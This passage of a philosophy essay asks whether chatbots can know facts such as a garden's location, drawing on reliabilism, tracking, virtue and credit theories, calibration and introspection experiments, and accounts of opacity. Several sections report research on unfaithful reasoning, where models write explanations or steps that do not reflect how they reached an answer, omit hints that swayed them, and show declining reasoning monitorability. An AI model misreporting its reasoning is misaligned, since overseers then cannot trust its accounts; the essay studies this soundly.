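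Lyons defends a rule that gives this result. He holds that the relevant type is the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that produced the belief, together with any general conditions that affect how it runs, which he calls parameters. In his example, looking up the product of two numbers in a large table, adding the first number to itself repeatedly, and doing long multiplication are three algorithms for the same task. The parameters for human vision include how bright the light is and how closely the person is paying attention. Lyons is writing about human psychology, but for a chatbot, parameters in his sense might include the length of the conversation and the setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

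If Lyons is right, whether the chatbot's belief is justified depends on an algorithm that users cannot observe and that its developers often cannot identify. Their ignorance makes it hard to tell whether the belief is justified, though it does not lower the algorithm's success rate. A table of test results sorted by topic may combine the results of several algorithms, some much more reliable than others.

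Goldman thinks we can often call a process reliable without being able to describe it. For example, Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry cannot say exactly how she holds the ball or chooses an angle, but he can see that her technique works. A user who has seen a chatbot answer hundreds of questions about Japan correctly seems to be in a similar position. However, Henry can see that Geraldine uses roughly the same technique each time, while the user cannot see whether the chatbot does. It may retrieve one location and guess the next.

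Other theories also need facts about the mechanism, so this need is not a special weakness of reliabilism. Juan Comesaña has argued that every theory of justified belief has to say what a belief is based on, and that this raises the generality problem or something very like it. Someone who thinks the chatbot is justified by its evidence would also have to find out whether it answered "Okayama" because of that evidence.

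### What measured error rates show

In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%.

The older model, o4-mini, gave slightly more correct answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But a reliabilist wants to know what proportion of a model's beliefs are true, and a model that declines to answer has not expressed a belief. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. Neither would count as reliable on questions of this kind. However, the questions in SimpleQA are unusually hard because they were chosen from ones that an earlier model had got wrong, so we can infer little from these results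 about how reliable either model is on easier questions, such as where a famous garden is.

AI assistants also do poorly on ordinary questions about the news. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported that journalists had examined about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Many of the problems concerned missing or misleading sources, so the 45% figure is not an error rate.

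A model's overall score may not reflect how reliable it is on a given subject. In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis published results on 6,000 questions from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models from three laboratories came top in different fields. To learn how reliable a chatbot is about Japanese gardens, we would have to ask it about a few hundred of them, in varied wordings, and count only the questions it answers. All these results date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models, so the chatbots people use in late 2026 may have different error rates.

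Even very high accuracy would leave the mechanism uncertain. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the first result did not come simply from memorising noise. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal on the basis of the network's output. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West later suggested that it had learned to recognise smiles, which were more common in the photographs of non-criminals. If so, it was a fairly reliable smile detector and would misclassify smiling criminals.

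Durán thinks that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm without looking inside it, based on facts about how experts designed, tested and used it, much as biologists can trust a microscope because its makers followed the laws of optics. His account covers what people may believe on the basis of an algorithm's output, not whether the algorithm itself knows anything.

### Tracking the truth

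Robert Nozick's tracking theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), rules out luck in a different way, with two conditions on S's belief that p. The first, known as sensitivity, is that S would not believe p if p were false. The second, adherence, is that S would still believe p if it were still true in slightly different circumstances.

In their survey of theories of knowledge, Fierro and colleagues mistakenly attribute the justified-true-belief definition to Nozick and say that Gettier was challenging Nozick. Gettier's paper appeared in 1963, long before Nozick's book, and Nozick's own account requires a belief to track the truth but does not require justification. The mistake matters here because tracking is easier to test on a language model than justification is.

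To test sensitivity, researchers could train one model on texts that place Koraku-en in Okayama and another on texts that are identical except that they place it in Hiroshima. If both models answer "Okayama", their answers do not depend on what people wrote about the garden's location. Training a large model twice would be extremely expensive, but researchers could use small models, or further train an existing model on texts about an invented garden.

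If the second model answers "Hiroshima", the experiment shows that its answers depend on the texts, but not quite that they depend on the facts, because the texts it believed were false. Nozick's condition is about what the model would have believed if the garden really had been in Hiroshima. Guidebooks would then presumably have said so, and the model would have learned this from them. The model's belief is sensitive to the garden's location only because the people who wrote the guidebooks were sensitive to it.

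Facts that change are a harder test. Suppose a museum could easily have moved last month, after a chatbot's training ended, but didn't. The chatbot gives the right address, but it would have given the same one if the museum had moved, so it fails Nozick's condition. Many people who visited the museum last year would fail it too, yet we would normally say they know where the museum is. This is one reason to think the condition is too strict. A chatbot with a search tool would do better if the museum's website was up to date.

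Researchers can also easily change the evidence in a model's prompt. For example, they could paste in a description of Koraku-en with the name of the city changed and see whether the answer changes. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports similar experiments. Models were accurate and confident when the evidence in the prompt was true and relevant, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence made them less accurate and less confident, though a good reasoner would ignore it. If a remark about the weather makes a chatbot less likely to say that Koraku-en is in Okayama, its belief shows weak adherence. However, these experiments mainly test how a model uses the text in its prompt, and a model might respond badly to such text even if it learned the garden's location well in training.

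Nozick saw that his conditions had to take account of the method a believer uses. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was fine, and she would still believe he was well. But she would then be relying on their word, whereas in fact she knows he is well because she can see him. The relevant question is what she would have believed by looking at him if he were ill. Lyons notes that Nozick's methods resemble the processes of reliabilism. To test a chatbot's belief this way, we would again have to know which method it used.

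Ernest Sosa and others have replaced sensitivity with safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. A chatbot that confused Koraku-en with Koishikawa Korakuen, a garden in Tokyo, might usually answer "Okayama" but sometimes "Tokyo", because it chooses its words partly at random. Its answer of "Okayama" would be right, but could easily have been wrong. One can test for this by asking the same question a hundred times, without knowing anything about the mechanism. The test is not perfect, since a chatbot could give the same answer every time for a bad reason, as Jones does with his elms.

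### Sosa and apt belief

Sosa compares believing with archery. He calls a belief accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from the believer's competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. He thinks apt belief is enough for the basic kind of knowledge that animals also have. He also recognises a higher, reflective kind, which requires the believer to have a view of its own competence.

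A model could meet this account if it has a competence for answering questions about places and that competence explains why its answer is true. Researchers can partly test this. Fierro and colleagues describe how a 2024 study by Eden Biran and colleagues excluded facts that a model could get right even when an essential part of the question was missing. If a chatbot answers "Okayama" when asked only for the city of an unnamed Japanese garden, its correct answer to the full question may also be a guess, and therefore accurate but not apt.

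The engineers who trained the model gave it this competence, but that doesn't show that the success is theirs. An archer who learned everything she knows from a coach still hits the target herself. The people who wrote about Koraku-en have a better claim to the credit. A tracing of a good drawing is accurate mainly because of the skill of the person who drew the original. A model that repeats a single memorised sentence about the garden is rather like the tracer, but if it combines many texts, some of them wrong, and gives the right city, its success owes more to its own ability.

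*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the first picture. It describes language models as "reliable transmission mechanisms" for information that people have already reasoned about, and argues that a model trained on inaccurate text will reproduce the errors. Cappelen and Dever disagree, arguing that models reject some of what is in their training data and know some things that are not in it. Each claim may be true of some facts. A model may reject an error only because most of its training texts contradict it, in which case the writers who got it right still deserve much of the credit.

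The writers cannot deserve credit for a result that none of them had. Durán mentions that AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure even when scientists know of no similar structure. Nobody knew these structures in advance, so nobody could have passed them on. The success is due to some combination of AlphaFold, the people who built it, and the scientists whose data they used.

### Zagzebski and the motive to reach truth

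On Linda Zagzebski's account, a person knows something when they reach the truth through acts of intellectual virtue, such as open-mindedness or careful attention. This requires more than competence, because these virtues include a motive to reach the truth as well as reliable success in doing so. She compares them with moral virtues. If a fair and careful judge convicts the wrong man because someone has fabricated the evidence, and the real killer then secretly takes the convicted man's place, the judge sentences the right man, but not because of those virtues.

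Fierro and colleagues adapt this to language models by requiring that a model's cause for believing p be "motivated only by truthfulness". The word "only" makes the condition too strict even for people, because a historian who also wants to win a prize can still know when a queen died. Krzanowski and Lipińska think we could not apply the idea of virtue to machines without redefining it.

If training has given a model the aims of reaching the truth and pleasing people, we can sometimes test which is stronger. Suppose a chatbot says that a garden is in Okayama, and the user insists, wrongly, that it is in Kyoto. If the chatbot immediately agrees, the aim of pleasing people seems stronger. But if it keeps its answer, that may be only because it has learned that people prefer chatbots that do so.

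The motive could belong to the engineers instead. If the chatbot gives true answers because they want it to, they meet Zagzebski's requirement of motive. But they may never have heard of Koraku-en, in which case they don't have the belief. The chatbot has the belief, if anyone does, but it lacks the motive. On her account, then, neither would seem to know where the garden is.

But Zagzebski's requirement seems too strong for simple cases of human knowledge. When the lights go out at night, a person in the room knows it has gone dark without trying to find out. Zagzebski can reply that an intellectually virtuous person would also believe their eyes when they had no reason to doubt them. This reply makes the requirement easier to meet, and a chatbot that usually responded well to evidence might then meet it too.

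### Greco and Lackey on credit

John Greco holds that knowledge is success through ability. When someone knows something, their ability is an important part of why they got it right, and in this sense they deserve credit for it, though not moral praise. For example, someone who sees a tree in front of them deserves credit because their eyesight explains why their belief is true.

Which part of an explanation seems important depends on what we want to explain. If we ask why one chatbot gives the right location for Koraku-en while another puts it in Tokyo, we will point to a difference between the chatbots or in how their engineers trained them. If we ask why a chatbot is right about Koraku-en but wrong about a small temple garden, we will probably point to how many people have written about each. So on Greco's view, we may be right to credit the chatbot in one conversation and the writers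 in another. That would be awkward for anyone who thinks there is a single answer to whether the chatbot knows.

Jennifer Lackey argues that human knowledge does not always require credit of this kind. In a 2007 article, she describes a visitor who arrives at Chicago's railway station and asks the first adult he meets for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city extremely well and gives him perfect directions. The visitor now knows where the tower is, but his belief is true much more because of the passer-by's ability than because of his own.

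If Lackey is right, we cannot show that a chatbot lacks knowledge merely by showing that the writers of its training text deserve most of the credit. The passer-by likewise deserves most of the credit for what the visitor knows, and almost everyone who knows where Koraku-en is without having been there owes that knowledge mostly to other people.

Greco replies that credit can be shared. A footballer who scores easily after a brilliant pass still deserves some credit for the goal. Sosa similarly allows that a belief can be true because of a competence that belongs partly to other people. Lackey responds that if a small contribution is enough for credit, people in Gettier cases will deserve credit too, since they also use their abilities to some extent. Smith, for instance, correctly counted the coins in Jones's pocket.

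The visitor makes a small contribution of his own. He asked an adult and not a toddler, and he would have doubted directions that led into Lake Michigan. A model in training does not choose what it reads, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to predict false sentences as well as true ones, but the model may still learn to rely on some texts more than others. In a 2023 study, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave language models further training on definitions that carried one of two tags. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the rest of the training data, and definitions with the second did not. When the models were later given new definitions, they made more use of those with the first tag. Like the visitor's choice of the first adult he met outside the station, this is a crude way of telling good informants from bad ones.

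## Whether a knower needs access to its own grounds

A model may have learned to rely on some texts more than others without being able to identify which ones or explain why it gives a particular answer, such as "Okayama". It is then opaque to itself as well as to its developers. Reliabilists can allow that such a model has knowledge, but many internalists cannot, because they hold that a belief is justified only if the believer can become aware of what supports it.

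### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that a knower needs access to its own grounds, using the example of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence about where the President is.

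Simple reliabilism implies that Norman knows where the President is. BonJour disagrees, because as far as Norman can tell his belief is only a hunch, and it is irrational to be sure of something because of a hunch. Someone who had studied Norman's record could reasonably rely on him, but BonJour denies that this record can make the belief reasonable for Norman, who doesn't know about it. Similarly, a user who has tested a chatbot on hundreds of gardens may have good reason to believe its next answer even though the chatbot has none.

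In 1990, Keith Lehrer described Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Mr Truetemp accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says Mr Truetemp has correct information but does not know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are correct.

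A chatbot resembles Mr Truetemp in that other people gave it the mechanism that makes it reliable. Unlike both men, it has some information about itself. Its training text probably includes articles about how often language models are right, and if asked, it may say that it is more reliable about famous places than obscure ones. This information would be a reason to trust the answer "Okayama". But the chatbot would presumably have given the same answer without it, so its belief does not seem to rest on that information.

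The strength of these examples depends on our reactions to them, which may not be very stable. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that volunteers were more willing to say that Mr Truetemp knew the temperature just after reading about somebody who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing just after reading about somebody who clearly had it.

### Animals, children and forgotten evidence

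Externalists reply that a strict access requirement would rule out many obvious cases of knowledge. A three-year-old who has just seen milk in the fridge knows it is there, but she has probably never considered whether eyesight is reliable. A dog may know its owner is at the door without being able to consider such a question at all.

An internalist can weaken the requirement so that a knower must be aware of something that supports her belief but need not be able to explain why it is good evidence. The child is aware of how the inside of the fridge looked, and perhaps the dog is aware of a sound. Children and dogs can then know things, but Norman still cannot, because nothing he is aware of supports his belief. A chatbot seems closer to Norman, unless Cappelen and Dever are right that its inclination to continue a text in a particular way is itself evidence.

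Forgotten evidence is a problem for the weaker version too. In a 1999 article, Alvin Goldman described Sally, who once read in a reputable newspaper that broccoli is good for her. She has forgotten where she learned this, but she still believes it and seems to know it. An internalist might say that Sally is aware of having a good memory, and that this supports her belief. Goldman answers that she would be just as aware of this if she had read about broccoli in an untrustworthy tabloid, and then her belief would not be justified. The two cases differ in where she read it, and she no longer has access to that fact. Most people who know where Koraku-en is probably couldn't say where they learned it either, so it would be unfair to demand this of a chatbot.

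Michael Bergmann argues that any access requirement faces a dilemma. If Norman must justifiably believe that his clairvoyance is reliable, then he also needs access to something that supports this second belief, and must justifiably believe that it does, and so on without end. Alternatively, he might only have to be aware of something, such as a peculiar feeling that comes with his clairvoyant beliefs. But if he has no view about what the feeling indicates, he is hardly better off than he would be without it.

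Externalists still have to explain why so many people think that Norman lacks knowledge. Goldman argues that Norman, a normal adult, could have asked himself why he believed that the President was in New York, and would have found no good reason. Because he ignored reasoning available to him, his belief is not justified. The dog has no such reasoning available, so it can know things without meeting this requirement. If this is right, a chatbot that can write several pages about the reliability of language models may have to meet a higher standard than the dog.

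### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa compromises between these positions by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. Sosa can therefore say that Norman has animal knowledge of where the President is, and that people hesitate to call it knowledge because he lacks the reflective kind.

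In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa develops this with the example of Diana, a huntress who has to choose which shots to take. She may hit a distant animal in poor light through skill, even though she should not have attempted the shot. A hit is a better kind of success when a good sense of her own limits guided her decision to shoot. A chatbot would show something like this sense if it said where Koraku-en is but declined to guess the location of a small temple garden that hardly anyone has written about.

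The second belief, like the first, could be held without access to its grounds. Suppose the surgeon gives Mr Truetemp another device, which reliably makes him trust his thoughts about the temperature and distrust his thoughts about the humidity. He would then judge his own competence accurately but still have no idea why his thoughts about the temperature were correct. BonJour and Lehrer would hardly be satisfied. Developers who train a model to express doubt at the right times may be doing much the same as this surgeon.

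### Whether models can tell what they know

Researchers often test a model's sense of its limits by measuring its calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. Suppose that three chatbots each answer 100 questions about gardens and get 78 right:

- The first is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 24 are right. It is perfectly calibrated.
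- The second is 90% confident in every answer. It is overconfident by 12 percentage points.
- The third is 78% confident in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated too, but its confidence is no help in finding the 22 wrong answers.

Only the first chatbot could use its confidence to choose which questions to answer, as Diana chooses her shots. If it answered only the 60 questions it was most confident about, it would be right 90% of the time. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still lack a sense of its limits, and researchers also measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

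In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated on factual questions. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no", though they then improved the calibration by adjusting the models or their probabilities.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models estimate the probability that an answer they had proposed was correct, and the probability that they "know" the answer to a question, regardless of which answer they might give. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but the second estimate was less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

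Kadavath and colleagues used "knows" to mean that the model's answers are usually right when researchers sample many of them, which philosophers would call reliability. They usually trained an extra classifier on top of the model to predict whether it knew an answer. The classifier's success shows that the model contains information about its own reliability, but not that the model uses this information when it answers.

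Later training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) found that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before the later stages of training, but matched it less well afterwards. Some newer models signal uncertainty by declining to answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got nearly as many questions right as o4-mini, which rarely declined, so it seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. But it still answered many questions it should have declined.

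### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the source of such judgements inside two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the category. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

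Altering these features changed what the models did. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. It normally declined only some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all of them and also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common and led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger model.

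Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features makes the model say it has too little information to answer, but features for familiar names switch this response off. The model normally declined to answer questions about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model claimed fairly consistently that he plays chess.

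A model with such features has only crude access to whether it is likely to be right. Anthropic found that Claude can invent an answer when it recognises a person's name but knows nothing else about them. Similarly, a chatbot might make up the name of Koraku-en's designer because it recognises "Koraku-en". People make related mistakes. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that our judgements about our own memory can depend on shallow cues, such as how familiar something seems.

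### How a model says it reached an answer

Knowing that one is likely to be right is different from knowing why. When Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found that one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when they asked Claude how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

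People also give wrong accounts of why they made a choice. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked what they thought was the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, and mistake this for introspection. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation.

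Someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head and then misdescribes her method still knows that the answer is 95, so knowledge does not require an accurate account of how one reached the answer. Internalists can agree, because they require access to reasons, not to the workings of the brain. The schoolbook method is a good reason to believe that the sum is 95, but Claude did not reach its answer that way. In this respect it resembles Ingrid, who ignored her good evidence and relied on a black cat, although Claude's actual method was probably much more reliable than her superstition.

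The same problem affects models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers could see it compute the square root of 64 internally, matching its written steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written steps described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

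Other researchers have tested this without looking inside the models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

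More capable models do not necessarily give a better account of their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, meaning that its written steps had become a poorer guide to what the model is doing. This does not by itself show that Astra confabulates more than earlier models, because written reasoning can also become less informative by leaving more out, as when an experienced mathematician skips steps that a student would write down.

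### Detecting an injected thought

A model's claims about its own states are hard to check when nobody knows what those states are. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) avoids this by putting a known state into the model. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations, told it that he might be injecting thoughts, and asked whether it detected one.

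To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the word correctly. Identifying the word would prove little by itself, because adding the activations for "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread anyway. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injected thought, none of Anthropic's publicly released Claude models reported one.

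In another experiment, Lindsey made it look as if Claude had replied "bread" to an unrelated question. When asked about this, Claude said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before that point, Claude said it had meant the word. So Claude seems to consult its earlier activations, and not only the text, when it judges whether it meant to say something. The experiment also shows that Claude can be deceived this way, since it had not chosen the word in either case.

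Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best setting for each, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of trials and Llama in 32%, but neither identified the concept in more than 14%. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't tell what it was, so they guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection.

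Even the detection result may partly reflect a general tendency to say yes. With one setting, the injections also made Qwen say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than this, so the tendency does not explain the whole result.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think the models may be detecting something even less specific. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. Even when the models could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, they could not reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts.

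Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires one of a system's states to represent another. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number was unusually high might detect injections very well, but it would not represent anything about the model's thoughts. Claude might do better on their test, but they did not include it because outside researchers cannot alter its activations.

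Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the mechanism is more complicated than a single number. In Gemma3-27B, many features respond to injections and switch off others that would make the model answer "no". Before the later stages of training, the model could not detect injections and reported injected thoughts about as often without one as with one. The ability also appears to be partly hidden. When the researchers disabled the model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7%.

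Even if these models can introspect on a disturbance that researchers caused, they may not have access to what supports their ordinary beliefs. A model could detect every injected thought and still be unable to say why it believes that Koraku-en is in Okayama.

### Understanding what knowledge is

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fifteen models, including GPT-4o, could distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. The researchers wrote 500 true sentences and 500 similar false ones, and turned them into 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model whether he holds it. When a user said he believed that cracking his knuckles would give him arthritis and asked whether he believed this, GPT-4o replied that it could not tell.

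Suzgun and colleagues found that the models recognised users' true beliefs 92% of the time, but users' false beliefs only 54% of the time. When a third person held the false belief, the models recognised it 81% of the time. They also did not reliably treat knowledge as factive, meaning that only truths can be known, and had trouble with questions such as whether James knows that Mary knows something.

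Some of these mistakes may reflect a habit of correcting users more than confusion about belief. Developers train chatbots not to agree with false claims, so a chatbot may respond to the claim about arthritis when the question is about what the user believes. This would also help explain why the models did better with other people's beliefs. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may answer differently.

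Understanding the concept of knowledge is different from knowing things. A two-year-old can know where her shoes are before she understands that other people may have false beliefs about where they are. An expert on the concept of knowledge may have no idea where the garden Koraku-en is. Even a perfect score or a zero on this test therefore wouldn't show how much a model knows about gardens.

But the concept may be necessary for reflective knowledge. To believe that its answer about Koraku-en is apt, a model needs some idea of the difference between being right through competence and being right by luck. The test bears on this only indirectly, because its questions were about the beliefs of users and imaginary people, not the models' own.

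### What the accounts of knowledge require

Most reliabilists would say that a chatbot can know where Koraku-en is even if it confabulates its explanations, just as the shoppers knew they were looking at stockings even though they confabulated theirs. Sosa's animal knowledge is also compatible with confabulation. Timothy Williamson holds that people can know something without being in a position to know that they know it, so on his view a model's poor insight into itself would not show that it lacks knowledge. But if Goldman is right about Norman, a reliabilist should care about signs of unfamiliarity. A chatbot that answers despite having such a sign available may be ignoring a reason for doubt, and its belief may then be unjustified even if it is true.

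Sosa's reflective knowledge comes in degrees, and some models may have a little of it. They can often tell which questions they are likely to get right, roughly as Sosa's huntress Diana judges which shots she is likely to make. But their judgement often depends on whether a name in the question is familiar.

BonJour's requirement is hardest to meet when an answer comes from the weights alone, because none of these experiments shows that a model has access to what supports such an answer. It is easier to meet when the support is in the conversation. Suppose a chatbot finds the ministry's text about the garden and cites it for the answer "Okayama". If the chatbot would have given a different city had the text named one, it has correctly identified what its answer depends on. If it also has good reason to trust the ministry, an internalist has much less reason to compare it with Norman. An internalist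 could then hold that the chatbot knows where Koraku-en is only after the search, even if it would have answered "Okayama" before the search too.

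## What opacity is, and to whom a system is opaque

When a chatbot cites the ministry's text for its answer, a user can see what the answer is supposed to rest on. When it answers "Okayama" from its weights alone, users cannot see this, and usually developers cannot either. People generally mean this when they call language models opaque, or black boxes. But users and developers lack different information, for different reasons, and some of what they lack has little to do with whether the chatbot knows where Koraku-en is.

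### Humphreys's definition

The standard definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process at that time. The process is essentially opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

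Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process, a person and a time, so to say that language models are opaque is incomplete unless we add to whom and when. Long division is opaque to a child who has not learned the method, but may not be opaque to the same child a month later. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity also comes in degrees, which seems right, since someone may know most of the relevant elements of a process but not all of them.

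According to Humphreys, which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. It can also depend on the person. One mathematician may think a step in a proof is an important part of the justification, while another thinks it is too trivial to include.

Whether a language model is essentially opaque depends on which facts count as relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to every human being. Llama-3-8B, the small model in the platypus test, has about eight billion weights and does roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so somebody who checked one multiplication a second would need about 250 years to check a single token. By the same standard, an ordinary weather forecast would also be essentially opaque. If only larger facts are relevant, such as whether the model retrieved the garden's location or guessed a city with a well-known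 castle, nothing in human nature obviously prevents us from finding them out.

Even checking every multiplication would not reveal larger-scale facts about the system. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would know how to recognise the water's temperature or turbulence in it. A printout of a model's activations presents much the same problem.

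### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Chatbots can be opaque for all three reasons. A company may keep its model's weights and training data secret. If it publishes the weights, most users won't know what to do with them. Even an engineer who has the weights and the training data must make sense of billions of numbers. Doboszewski and Elder contrast this last kind of opacity with that of COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely people are to reoffend. Outsiders cannot examine COMPAS because it is proprietary, but its documentation suggests it is not too complex to understand.

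Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. In "shallow" opacity, a bank's customer cannot learn why a system rejected her application, although the bank could find out. In "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. In "deep" opacity, the experts cannot possibly know what the system might do. Müller is mainly concerned with privacy. A company that cannot know what a system might do with its data cannot honestly guarantee anyone's anonymity.

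Standard opacity is hard to tell from deep opacity because we would have to know what future research could discover. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle, and this distinction has a similar difficulty. One way a system can be opaque in principle, on their account, is that nobody yet knows the mathematics that governs it. But if somebody could work out the mathematics next year, the system seems to be opaque only in practice. The same objection applies to most claims that language models are opaque in principle.

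### What the developers of a language model know

In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three things we may know about a computational system: how its algorithm works as a whole, how its code implements the algorithm, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input. The table applies her distinction to a company that has trained its own language model.

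| Level | What the developers know | What they often do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The architecture, the training objective, the rule for adjusting the weights, and every weight | What procedure the trained model follows when it answers a question about Koraku-en |
| Code | The software that trains and runs the model, which engineers can read | Which weights do the work that particular lines of code would do in an ordinary program |
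| Particular run | The prompt, the settings, the hardware and, if they record them, the activations | Which activations made "Okayama" likely, and what change would have led to another answer |

In ordinary programming, people choose an algorithm and then write code for it. The developers of a language model choose a training algorithm, and training produces a second procedure, for answering questions, which nobody chose. Creel's first level therefore covers both the training algorithm, which the developers understand quite well, and the learned procedure, which they may hardly understand at all.

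Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes the same difference in medical research. Psychiatrists can choose which features of a brain scan a program should use, such as the thickness of the cortex, and explain why these features matter. A deep neural network can construct its own features from the pixels, which makes it hard to tell whether they make medical sense. It might sort images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information accidentally left in the image.

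The developers also know only some of what is in the training data. They have the files, but nobody has read all the trillions of words in them. They may not know whether the files describe Koraku-en once or ten thousand times, though they could search for its name.

### Learning opacity and prediction opacity

If researchers knew exactly how a model's weights produce "Okayama", they might still not understand how training produced those weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) separates these two kinds of ignorance. Prediction opacity is our ignorance of which real-world patterns a trained network has encoded. Learning opacity is our lack of understanding of how the weights change during training, and it can affect even designers with full access to the process.

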